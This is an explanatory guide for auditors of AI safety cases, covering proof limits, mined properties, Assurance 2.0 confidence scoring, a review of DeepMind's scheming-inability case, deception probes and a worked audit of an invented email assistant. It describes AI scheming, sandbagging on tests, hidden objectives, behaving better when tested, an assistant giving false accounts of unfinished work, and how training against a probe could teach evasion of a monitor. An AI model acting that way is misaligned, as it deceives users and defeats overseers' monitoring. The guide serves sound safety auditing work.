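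The proof applies to the five numbers the network receives, whether or not they describe the two aircraft correctly. If a sensor reports the other aircraft in the wrong place, or the software scales a distance wrongly, the network can give dangerous advice without violating the property. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the full argument into three steps. The first proves the property for the network, the second extends the proof to include the code that converts the network's inputs and outputs, and the third extends it to the whole program. Developers who offer only the first step still need to give the auditor evidence for the other two, and for the sensors.

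*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs could still have been correct, because they assumed that the hardware would behave as designed. An attack that alters memory could change a neural network's weights, and the proof would then no longer apply to the network that is running.

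### Harms that have no formula

A verifier needs a property in mathematical form, and many of the most important harms have no mathematical definition. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the user and many facts about the world, so a formal definition would need a very detailed model of both. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Checking that it never lies would need the same. Deception is even harder to define, because the definition has to cover what the system is trying to make someone else believe, and researchers have no agreed formula for that.

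A developer can prove a substitute property, for instance that the chatbot never prints a number above the maximum dose of a drug. Even if the proof is flawless, the chatbot could still write the number in words or recommend taking the maximum dose twice. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that substitutes which work well in normal situations tend to fail once a system is optimised to satisfy them. An auditor should ask whether the developer trained the model against the same property that the proof covers. If so, the harmlessness of past outputs that satisfied the property is weaker evidence that future ones will be harmless.

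Some safety properties are much easier to state than others. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also point out that a whole system can have a clear specification even when its parts do not. An engineer can define a collision between a car and a person, even though nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

Even a clearly stated property can be mistranslated when it is written for the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues show that the one-line definition of robustness becomes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries. Users also have to negate the property by hand, so that the verifier searches for an input that violates it. Few auditors could spot a mistake in such a file, so they should ask for the property in a more readable language and for the program that translated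 it.

### How far can proof carry AI safety?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proof, or something close to it, should become the standard for powerful AI systems, mainly because testing can't give strong enough assurance. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release. They propose that developers supply three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. They would also accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

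One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that if an AI could carry out elaborate dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. Finally, they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

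The last reply is correct and gives developers a good reason to write down their assumptions, but it doesn't show that those assumptions will be good enough for a strong guarantee. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a guarantee needs a model that is right about everything the system might do, while a planner needs one that is right about the plan it chooses. The first reply works only if someone can estimate the uncertainty, which is hardest for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, and suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead. This is safer, but a verifier will be able to prove less as the set grows.

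Levy and Perl prefer statistical limits on failure because, they argue, exact proof is out of reach for networks of more than a few thousand neurons and outsiders rarely get the access it requires. That size limit doesn't apply to every method, since Murray cites recent work that applies the margin check to networks with billions of weights. But the margin check proves robustness around one input, which is a far simpler property than never causing harm. Statistical limits are reliable only if the tests resemble actual use.

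Proofs are becoming easier to produce, as Dalrymple and colleagues predicted would happen with AI's help. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the machine-checked proofs in the 2026 paper, and concentrated on auditing the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. George and colleagues built a system in which a proof and the running network use the same definition of the network, which makes it easier to connect the two, although the system's code for graphics chips remains unverified. These advances help with the verifier and with the match between the network and its mathematical description. They help much less with the world model, because a proof assistant can't check whether a model of human behaviour is true.

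Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that shows how much depends on this. Suppose a verifier proves that a system stays safe for n steps if the world model is right, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that the system really stays safe is then at least:

```
(1 − ε)^n
```

For 1,000 steps, this is 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000 and 99% if ε is 1 in 100,000. The proof removes the need to test the system in every situation the model allows, but someone still has to justify the value of ε. If the justification is a record of correct predictions, the 3/n rule applies to it. Supporting an ε of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent predictions without an error, made under the system's operating conditions.

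## Placing mined and proven properties in a safety case

A safety case usually combines several properties, some proven and some mined. Each property supports the main claim only through another claim about how its evidence relates to the system in use, and that claim needs evidence too.

### One claim with two supports

Suppose a hospital ward uses a pump that delivers drugs into a vein. A neural network reads each prescription and sets the highest safe rate for the patient. A short piece of ordinary code, the limiter, then cuts any requested rate that is above this maximum. The argument for the pump's safety might look like this:

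```
Main claim: on this ward, the pump never exceeds the patient's safe rate

  Proven: the limiter never passes on a rate above its maximum
     Linking claim: the code, arithmetic and inputs in the proof
     are the ones in the pump

  Mined: in 3,000 prescriptions, the network never set the maximum too high
     Linking claim: the 3,000 represent the ward's prescriptions,
     and the pattern will persist
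```

The linking claim for the proof is that the proof's scope matches the pump's use. A developer can support this claim by comparing the installed code with the proven code and by showing that the maximum always reaches the limiter as a valid number in the right units.

The mined property's linking claim is harder to support. The 3,000 prescriptions may all be for adults, while the ward also treats children. Even a representative sample covers only past prescriptions, and the pattern may no longer hold after the hospital adds a drug or the developer retrains the network. Lee and colleagues point out that some systems depend on a model that its supplier can change without notice. The developer should therefore state which changes would invalidate the claim.

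Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call such statements side claims. Their method for building safety cases, Assurance 2.0, is meant to produce reasoning steps in which the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. To meet that standard, the pump's safety case also needs a side claim that nothing else, such as a nurse's override or a faulty valve, can cause too high a rate. If a developer can't yet complete a step, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest inserting the placeholder "something missing here" so that the gap stays visible. Feakins and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a published template for AI safety cases, which attaches evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without an argument connecting the two.

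Even if every side claim is true, this argument doesn't show that the pump never exceeds the safe rate. The proof covers every input to the limiter, but 3,000 clean prescriptions show, at 95% confidence, only that the network errs on at most 1 in 1,000, and the main claim can't be stronger than that. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a developer can then either keep the strong claim with less confidence or make a weaker claim, which allows for some probability of harm, with more.

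### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might fail to support its claim. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, which look like this for the pump:

| Type | What it challenges | Mined property | Proven property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | The network set one maximum ten times too high | The limiter let through a rate above its maximum |
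| Undermining | The quality of the evidence | The pharmacists who checked the results had already seen the network's answers | The verifier has a bug |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The sample had no children's prescriptions | The proof is about last year's code |

Under Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves its claim, and every claim that depends on it, without support. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. That team's job is easier because it needs only one strong defeater.

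Bloomfield and Rushby's main example is a reliability claim based on random tests, and an auditor would treat a mined property the same way. The developer's evidence is that the system "passed N tests". Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this could also be true of an unreliable system, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. They therefore reword the evidence as N successive demands without a failure, and no other failures. The developer then needs side claims that the checker is sound, that the testers followed the procedure and that they tested the software actually in use.

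### Scoring evidence against the opposite claim

Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation. A developer may be very confident in a claim after seeing some evidence, but that confidence may have been there already. They therefore recommend confirmation measures, which compare how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. The idea goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. One popular measure, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

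```
score = (P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false))
        / (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))
```

Dividing top and bottom by P(evidence if true) turns this into a function of the likelihood ratio r:

```
score = (1 − r) / (1 + r)
```

The score is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Earlier examples gave a ratio of 0.77 for 520 clean tests of a claim to have halved a 0.1% failure rate, and about 0.05 for 3,000 clean tests of a property that either has no exceptions or fails once in 1,000 uses. Their scores are:

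```
r = 0.77:   0.23 / 1.77 ≈ 0.13
r = 0.05:   0.95 / 1.05 ≈ 0.90
```

If a model might recognise every test, its clean record has a ratio of 1 and scores 0. In the earlier example of a model that had learned to hide its behaviour, the ratio of 3 gives a score of −0.5.

A score of 0.90 does not mean that the claim is 90% likely to be true, because the claim's probability also depends on the auditor's starting odds. To combine independent pieces of evidence, an auditor should multiply their ratios and convert the product to a score, rather than add the scores. For example, two such pieces with a ratio of 0.77 each have a combined ratio of 0.59 and a combined score of 0.26.

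The score for a proof depends heavily on the claim. Suppose a verifier finds a proof half the time when a property is true throughout the domain, and once in 1,000 attempts when it isn't. For the claim that the property holds in the domain, the ratio is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and the score is 0.996. The auditor, however, wants to know whether the property holds in use. Suppose that if it doesn't, there is a 40% chance that every violation lies outside the proof's scope, where the verifier would have missed it. The ratio is then:

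```
(0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.001) / 0.5 ≈ 0.40
```

The score falls to 0.43, and even a perfect verifier would not raise it noticeably. Only evidence about the scope can do that.

Such numbers depend on estimated probabilities, and small changes in the estimates can change the result. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against calculating scores in most cases and prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high. The comparison is useful even without numbers. In one of their examples, a developer has validated a test checker against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the validation gives no information about the new ones.

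### How doubt accumulates

Once each part of an argument has enough evidence, an auditor may want to know how much confidence the whole argument deserves. If every supporting claim is necessary, the simplest cautious method is to add up the doubts about each one and subtract the total from 100%. The pump's argument has five parts: two properties, two linking claims and the side claim that nothing else can cause too high a rate. With 1% doubt about each, confidence in the main claim is at least 95%. If doubt about whether the sample represents the ward is 20% instead, that minimum falls to 76%. Removing all doubt about the proof would raise it to only 77%, so the developer should collect a more representative sample of prescriptions instead of improving the proof further.

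Barrett and colleagues applied the method to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This was an inability argument, meaning one that the system isn't capable of the harm. The part they examined claimed that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It had seven components, counting the side claims. To reach 95% confidence, each component needed about 99.3%:

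```
7 × (1 − p) = 0.05   →   p ≈ 0.993
```

Multiplying the seven probabilities gives almost the same answer. With lower illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three claims that rest on evidence, the product is 43%. Including the side claims reduces it to about 20%, and the cautious method guarantees nothing. A full safety case would have many more components.

These calculations can understate or overstate confidence. They count each new claim as another source of doubt, so a developer who spells out every assumption can end up with less confidence than one who leaves most of them out. They also assume that the argument is complete, so they can overstate confidence when something is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. In an interview study cited by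 Barrett and colleagues, only one of 19 practitioners had a positive view of such methods. Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented Assurance 2.0, have said that the absolute numbers mean little and are best used to compare versions of an argument. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since proposed a new method. An auditor can use the calculation to find the weakest part of a case, but shouldn't approve a system because the calculated confidence is 95%.

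### A published case under review

Some of the same researchers later applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case that a developer had published. In 2025, Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. It tested for both and concluded that the model lacked at least one.

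Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged how strongly the tests supported these conclusions:

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| The model does not reliably show the aware behaviour that the tasks measured | Moderate |
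| The model lacks the awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The drop from moderate to weak comes from the linking claim. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks required the model to realise that it could finish only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model might also fail such a task because it is bad at using tools. The tests mostly covered single sessions, but a deployed model might learn about its situation over many sessions or from documents in its prompt. The reviewers found that only two of the five stealth tests clearly supported DeepMind's claim. In another, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

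The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million. Neither involved concealment. Only the CrowdStrike crash meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could do the same, but they weaken DeepMind's premise by showing that ordinary oversight can let through a single disastrous change.

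The ratings are expert judgments. The reviewers gave no numerical scores because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to guard against the developer's bias, and had little contact with DeepMind. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and noted that DeepMind had already listed many of the defeaters. The review took six people about a day a week for three months, so an auditor can expect to spend months on a similar case.

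### When two kinds of evidence add up

DeepMind's argument appears to have a useful safeguard. If a scheming model needs both stealth and awareness, the argument only has to show that it lacks one of them. Safety engineers call an argument multi-legged when separate lines of support back the same claim. If an auditor thinks each of the two legs has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the legs are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%.

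But a model that deliberately underperforms on tests could make both legs wrong at once. If this possibility accounts for half of each leg's 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is about 5.3%. The second leg then roughly halves the doubt, whereas an independent leg would divide it by ten. The reviewers list deliberate underperformance as an open defeater for both legs.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood) traces this kind of argument to the engineering practice of including several differently designed versions of the same software in a system in case one fails. That practice has the same weakness. *The use of proof in diversity arguments* (Littlewood, 2000) says claims that the versions fail independently are not believable. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*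 (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies an idealised case close to the one here, in which one leg comes from verification and the other from statistical testing.

A proof and a mined property can share a weakness. Suppose a simpler pump takes each drug's maximum rate from a table. The developer offers a proof that the rate never exceeds the table's entry, and a mined property that the rate stayed within that entry in 3,000 infusions. If someone typed 60 instead of 6 for one drug, the proof is still valid and the record is still accurate, but the pump can deliver that drug at ten times the safe rate.

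Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds:

```
confidence with both     P(second, if the claim is true and given the first)
--------------------  =  ---------------------------------------------------
confidence with first              P(second, given the first)
```

The second piece adds most if it would be unlikely given the first piece alone but likely if the claim is also true. If the auditor accepts that the proof describes the real pump, a record checked against the same table is certain to be clean, whether the table is right or wrong. Both probabilities on the right are then 1, so the record adds no confidence that the pump is safe.

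The same number of tests gives a different result if pharmacists judge each infusion without looking at the table, because their check then doesn't depend on it. Suppose the auditor is 90% sure of the table after seeing the proof, and the pharmacists would have a 5% chance of missing a wrong entry. The probability of a clean record is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905, and a clean record raises the auditor's confidence to 0.9/0.905, or 99.4%.

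Tests against the old table can still be useful for a different doubt, which is whether the proof describes the real pump. They run on the installed code and hardware, with rounded arithmetic, all of which the proof takes for granted. An auditor can compare what each leg would catch:

| Possible fault | Proof about the code | Tests against the table | Tests against pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
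| A rare input that breaks the limiter | Would catch it | Would probably miss it | Would probably miss it |
| Installed code that differs from the proven code | Would miss it | Might catch it | Might catch it |
| A wrong entry in the table | Would miss it | Would miss it | Would probably catch it |

Lee and colleagues sort evidence into families, including empirical, mechanistic and formal. Two pieces of evidence from different families may still not be independent, so the auditor should list what each one assumes and look for assumptions they share.

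Expert opinions can share weaknesses too. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper estimated the probability of eight defeaters by questioning 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, which played 40 kinds of expert. For seven of the eight, the panel gave probabilities between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but 50 copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Claims that a hidden property is absent

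It is hardest to show that a model lacks something it could conceal, such as a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot verify such claims, however good the tests are. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu would accept behavioural tests as evidence for limits on bias, robustness and the presence of a capability.

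Under one proposal, developers would add three kinds of internal evidence to a safety case. The first is a linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether the property applies to a prompt. The second is activation patching, which changes selected activations and measures the effect on behaviour. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the mechanism emerged during that training. An independent body would set minimum standards in advance. A verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, even if it was a failure.

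The argument about identical records is correct for a model that hides the property in every test, but a clean record is still some evidence if the model recognises only some of the tests. The argument is therefore strongest against claims about very capable models, and against claims where one missed case would be disastrous.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one kind of weak evidence with another. A probe may predict the behaviour well without reading the part of the model that produces it. They reply that three methods are less likely to agree by accident. That is true, but the three methods are parts of one argument and can share a weakness. If they all use the same examples of the property, and those examples don't resemble what the model would hide, all three can agree and still be wrong.

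Rare deception would also be hard to detect from the number of alarms. In one cited study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and raised false alarms on 1% of honest ones. At those rates, over 3,000 responses, an honest model would cause about 30 alarms, and a model that deceives once in 1,000 responses would cause about 33. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large, so the count can't distinguish the two models. Someone would have to investigate each alarm, and interventions might help with that.

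Their pilot also avoids the hardest case, which is to show that a hidden objective is absent. It accepts only claims about behaviour that a verifier can decide on a held-out set of examples, such as that a model refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. This is a sensible place to start, but success would show only that internal evidence can strengthen such claims, not whether it can rule out a hidden objective. They expect the probes and some of the patching to be feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet the full set of methods for the largest models.

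Other researchers doubt that internal regularities can support safety claims at all. Seth and Sankarapu cite several, including some who found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. Ladner and Althoff's results also support this view, since a verifier could guarantee only two or three of 20 features under rewording. The best reply is that a regularity too fragile to rule out a problem can still help auditors find one. If a probe responds to signs of a hidden objective, and changing the activations it responds to changes the model's behaviour, the auditor has a serious defeater for the claim that there is no such objective. Seth and Sankarapu describe an experiment in which teams with interpretability tools did better at uncovering planted objectives than a team without access to the data, though that access may have helped as well as the tools. Still, for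 now, auditors will probably get more from using internal regularities to challenge a safety case than from accepting them as its main support.

A more modest position is that developers should claim less and rely on test records for what remains. Levy and Perl's statistical limits on failure fit this position, and the review of DeepMind's case partly supports it, since the narrow claims had moderate support. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues against relying on tests alone, because a general-purpose system has effectively unlimited inputs and outputs and no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance. Navaie wants safety claims to survive severe attempts to refute them, with stronger evidence for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse.

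Testing can put a statistical bound on a system's failure rate even when there are too many possible inputs to test them all. For example, testing a random sample of the ward's prescriptions gives an upper bound on the failure rate for that ward. The bound stops applying when the inputs change or someone deliberately searches for a failure, and both happen with general-purpose models. Test records are therefore a reasonable basis for a claim about a narrow, stable use in which an occasional failure is tolerable.

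The remaining objection is that a modest claim may be too weak for the decision. A hospital has to decide whether to connect the pump to patients, and the network's good performance on 3,000 prescriptions may not justify that. The developer can sometimes solve this by changing the system instead of the evidence, for example by restricting the pump to adult prescriptions and adding a fixed ceiling that engineers can prove the pump never exceeds. The safety case then relies less on the mined property, because failures of that property do less harm.

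A company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to place mined and proven properties in its safety case well. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the example of a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one. Without it, the customer doesn't know what the developer tested, and the developer doesn't know how the customer will use the system. An auditor should ask which of them is responsible for each linking claim.

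## A worked audit of a property never seen to fail

In this invented example, a developer sells an AI assistant that works in its customers' email and files. The assistant must not delete backups, send files to an address the customer hasn't approved, or give the customer a false account of its work. A linear probe scores the assistant's activations throughout each session, and the highest score is the session's signal. The developer reports that the assistant never takes a prohibited action when the signal is low, with no exception in 30,000 test sessions. The assistant handles 10 million sessions a day.

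This claim is more specific than most that real auditors receive. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies do not typically make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. But "never" is still too strong, because by the 3/n rule, 30,000 clean tests only show that the failure probability is below about 1 in 10,000, which allows up to about 1,000 violations a day.

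### What the 30,000 sessions were

The auditor first asks how the developer chose this property. The developer had trained a probe at each of 40 layers and tried 25 definitions of "low" for each probe, for a total of 1,000 candidates. If it had chosen among them using the same 30,000 sessions, the correction for selection would raise the bound to about 1 in 3,000, or 3,300 violations a day. The developer replies that it used earlier sessions to choose and has dated records to show this, so for now the auditor applies no correction.

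The next step is to count how often the condition applied. The signal was low in 29,700 sessions and high in the other 300. If it is also low in 99% of sessions in use, the estimate stays at about 1,000 violations a day, because the number of relevant tests and the number of relevant daily sessions both fall by 1%. If the signal had been low in only 3,000 of the tests but still low in 99% of sessions in use, finding no violations in testing would allow about 9,900 violations a day.

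The auditor also looks at the 300 sessions with a high signal and finds that the assistant took a prohibited action in 100 of them. If it had taken none there either, the property would have held for any signal, even a random number. But shuffling the signals among the 30,000 sessions would give about 99 of those 100 sessions a low signal, which would break the property. So the signal does seem to be related to the behaviour.

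That relationship looks much weaker when the auditor asks where the sessions came from. The developer wrote 300 templates and made 100 variants of each by changing names, dates and file types. All 100 prohibited actions came from one template, which asked the assistant to summarise work it had failed to finish. Every variant of that template led to a false account, which suggests that variants of a template share one outcome. If so, the record amounts to about 300 tests, and the bound rises to 1%, which allows about 100,000 violations a day. If the correlation between variants were only 0.1, the record would count as about 2,750 tests, and the bound would allow about 11,000 violations a day.

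Selection could also still explain the probe's perfect record, because the later sessions came from the same 300 templates as the earlier ones and so were not really new. Only three templates produced a high signal. A probe that responded to three templates at random would have a 1 in 100 chance of responding to the one with the false accounts, so about ten of every 1,000 such probes would have a perfect record by luck.

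Outsiders can rarely make these checks from what developers publish. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the documents described how the tests depended on one another. Kaur proposes a 22-entry form for every clean result, with entries that include what counts as one test, how strongly related prompts are correlated, and the strongest claim the result supports.

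### Searching for an exception

The auditor asks who tried to break the property and learns that two of the developer's engineers spent an afternoon on it. A serious search would look for counterexamples, sessions in which the assistant takes a prohibited action while the signal stays low. Attackers who can read the activations can reword a request repeatedly and keep the versions that lower the signal. Those who can't should at least try cases the templates left out, such as very long sessions, other languages, and instructions hidden in files.

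Suppose five skilled people then search for three weeks and find nothing. As a positive control, the developer can train ten altered copies of the assistant, each of which takes a prohibited action in some situation without raising the signal, and have the team search those too. If the team finds the planted exception in nine of the ten, its failure to find one in the real assistant has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. With only ten copies, the 95% interval for the team's success rate is 60% to 98%, so the ratio could be as high as 0.4. It could be higher still if real exceptions are harder to find than planted ones.

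### What can be proven, and what could change

No current verifier could prove the property for a model of this size. Gopinath and colleagues describe a way to make such proofs easier by splitting them at a middle layer. One part shows that every input in the domain produces a certain activation pattern, and the other shows that the pattern guarantees the right output. The developer's property corresponds to the second part. Proving it would not constrain what the assistant does when the signal is high.

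But the assistant can act only through ordinary code. One module sends files and another deletes them. Engineers can prove that, whatever the assistant requests, the sending module refuses any address that isn't on the customer's list and the deleting module refuses to delete a backup. These proofs hold whether the signal is high or low. They assume that the assistant has no other way to send or delete files, so the auditor should check, for example, whether it can write and run its own programs.

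The proofs don't help with the third prohibition, because nobody has a formula for what counts as a false account of the assistant's work. The safety case still needs the mined property for that prohibition, but if the property fails, that can no longer lead to a leaked file or a destroyed backup.

The auditor then asks why the property should hold. The developer might say that the probe detects the assistant's intention to mislead. If so, pushing the activations along the probe's direction should change how often the assistant gives false accounts, and the developer can test this. Without such an explanation, almost any change could break the link between the signal and the behaviour, most obviously retraining, but also compressing the weights, adding a tool or rewriting the assistant's standing instructions.

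Training the assistant to keep the signal low would be the most dangerous change. This might reduce the false accounts, but it might also teach the assistant to give them without raising the signal. The property would then fail in the cases it is meant to cover. An auditor should ask whether the developer has ever used the signal in training, even indirectly, for instance by choosing the model version with the fewest high readings.

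### Four verdicts and their wording

The auditor can reach four verdicts, and each permits different wording in the report:

| Verdict | When it applies | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Someone has confirmed an exception, or the developer can't explain how it counted | "The claim that the assistant never does this is false", or "is unsupported" if nobody has found an exception |
| Use only as a lead for testing | The record is clean, but the tests were selected, related or unlike real use | "The developer saw no exception in tests from 300 templates. This finding guided further tests and carries no weight in the safety case." |
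| Accept as a bounded statistical claim | The developer fixed the property in advance and drew independent tests from real use, and the checker is reliable | "At 95% confidence, version 4.1 gives a false account in fewer than 1 in 10,000 low-signal sessions like those of November. This allows up to about 1,000 a day." |
| Accept as proven within a scope | An independent program has checked the proof, and it matches the installed code | "Module 2.3 sends no file to an address outside the customer's list, provided that all files leave through it." |

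Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. They point out that a fragile claim may still be true, so an auditor who calls an unsupported claim false needs evidence for that too.

For now, the developer's property is only a hypothesis to investigate. Even the 1% bound applies only to sessions like the templates, and nobody has shown that customers' sessions resemble them.

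To reach the third verdict, the developer could freeze the probe and threshold, then draw 30,000 low-signal sessions at random from its logs, at most one per customer. Reviewers who can't see the signal would compare each account with what the assistant did. At five minutes a session, this takes 2,500 hours, or about 310 working days, which is probably manageable for a company with 10 million sessions a day. Using logged sessions also removes most of the worry that the assistant behaves better when it recognises a test, because these sessions were not tests.

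Suppose the reviewers find one false account among the 30,000. The auditor must then reject "never", but can still accept a claim that bounds the violation rate. The 95% upper limit on that rate rises to about 1 in 6,300, or nearly 1,600 violations a day. The auditor should therefore give a verdict on a specific wording of the property. "No evidence of prohibited actions" is a poor wording because it fits a record of 300 independent tests just as well as one of 30,000.

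### A monitor that watches the signal

The developer could also build a runtime monitor from the property, which raises an alarm whenever the signal is high. The claim in the safety case would then be that someone notices when the assistant gives a false account, rather than that it never gives one. This may be enough if the customer can correct the mistake in time, but for a leaked file, the monitor would have to stop the file before it left. The auditor needs to know who receives the alarm, how quickly they respond and what they can still undo.

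Prophecy can work as a monitor of this kind, using its mined rules to label each new output correct, incorrect or uncertain. However, a monitor that relied only on Prophecy's rule for misread digits would have missed 70% of the misread test images.

False alarms can make a monitor very expensive. If the signal is high in 1% of sessions, the assistant will cause 100,000 alarms a day. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 1,040 people working eight-hour shifts, and if 1,000 of the alarms were genuine, the other 99% would be false. The 1% rate is a reasonable assumption, since the deception probes that Seth and Sankarapu cite also raised false alarms on 1% of honest responses. A second automatic check that dismissed 99% of the false alarms would cut the staff to about 21, but it would probably dismiss some genuine ones too.

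More seriously, the monitor can't detect a false account that leaves the signal low. Those are the cases that violate the developer's property, so a long period without alarms is no evidence that the property holds.

The monitor's miss rate has to be estimated from the known false accounts, not from the number of test sessions. All 100 known false accounts raised the signal. If they were independent, the monitor would miss at most 3% of false accounts, at 95% confidence. But all 100 came from one template whose variants behave alike, so they amount to a single case. At the same confidence level, one success is compatible with a monitor that misses up to 95% of false accounts.

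The developer can partly make up for this by having people review a random sample of low-signal sessions every day. Reviewing 1,000 sessions a day would take about ten people and cover 30,000 sessions in 30 days.

### When the evidence expires

An auditor's report should say what period its evidence covers and what would end its validity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, gives its assessment window (16 February to 16 March) before its summary. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months.

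For the invented assistant, the statistical claim should lapse as soon as the developer changes the weights, the tools, the standing instructions or the probe. It should also lapse if the customers change, for example if a hospital chain starts using the assistant. Otherwise, the daily reviews can keep the claim up to date by adding 1,000 new sessions and dropping the oldest 1,000, so that it always rests on the last 30 days. If the reviews stop, the auditor can let the claim stand for a stated period, such as another month, and then withdraw it.

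The proofs about the two modules apply until someone changes the code or gives the assistant another way to send or delete files, so they don't need an expiry date.

After retraining, the count of reviewed sessions restarts at zero. With 1,000 reviews a day and no violations found, the evidence is consistent with up to 30,000 violations a day after the first day, 3,000 after ten days and 1,000 after thirty. A developer who retrains every week would never get this limit below about 4,300. To lower it further, the developer would have to review more sessions, retrain less often or show that the new version works the same way as the old one.

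A comparison of the two versions on a few hundred prompts could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%.

### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

Even a carefully worded report can cite evidence unrelated to its conclusion. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how easily this happens when a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, writes the report. The model received 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For each one, it had to identify the issues, such as who must do what, and cite its evidence.

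Yoo kept the passages, the instructions and the model the same and changed only the evidence supplied. Ten packages of evidence were used to produce 600 reports. One package contained key sentences from the passage. Another contained internal evidence from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, such as the labels of sparse features that were active as it read the passage. A third combined the two. As a control, Yoo supplied internal evidence from a different passage without telling the model.

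Reviewers scored the reports from these four packages from 1 to 5. Higher is better, except for misuse of evidence:

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

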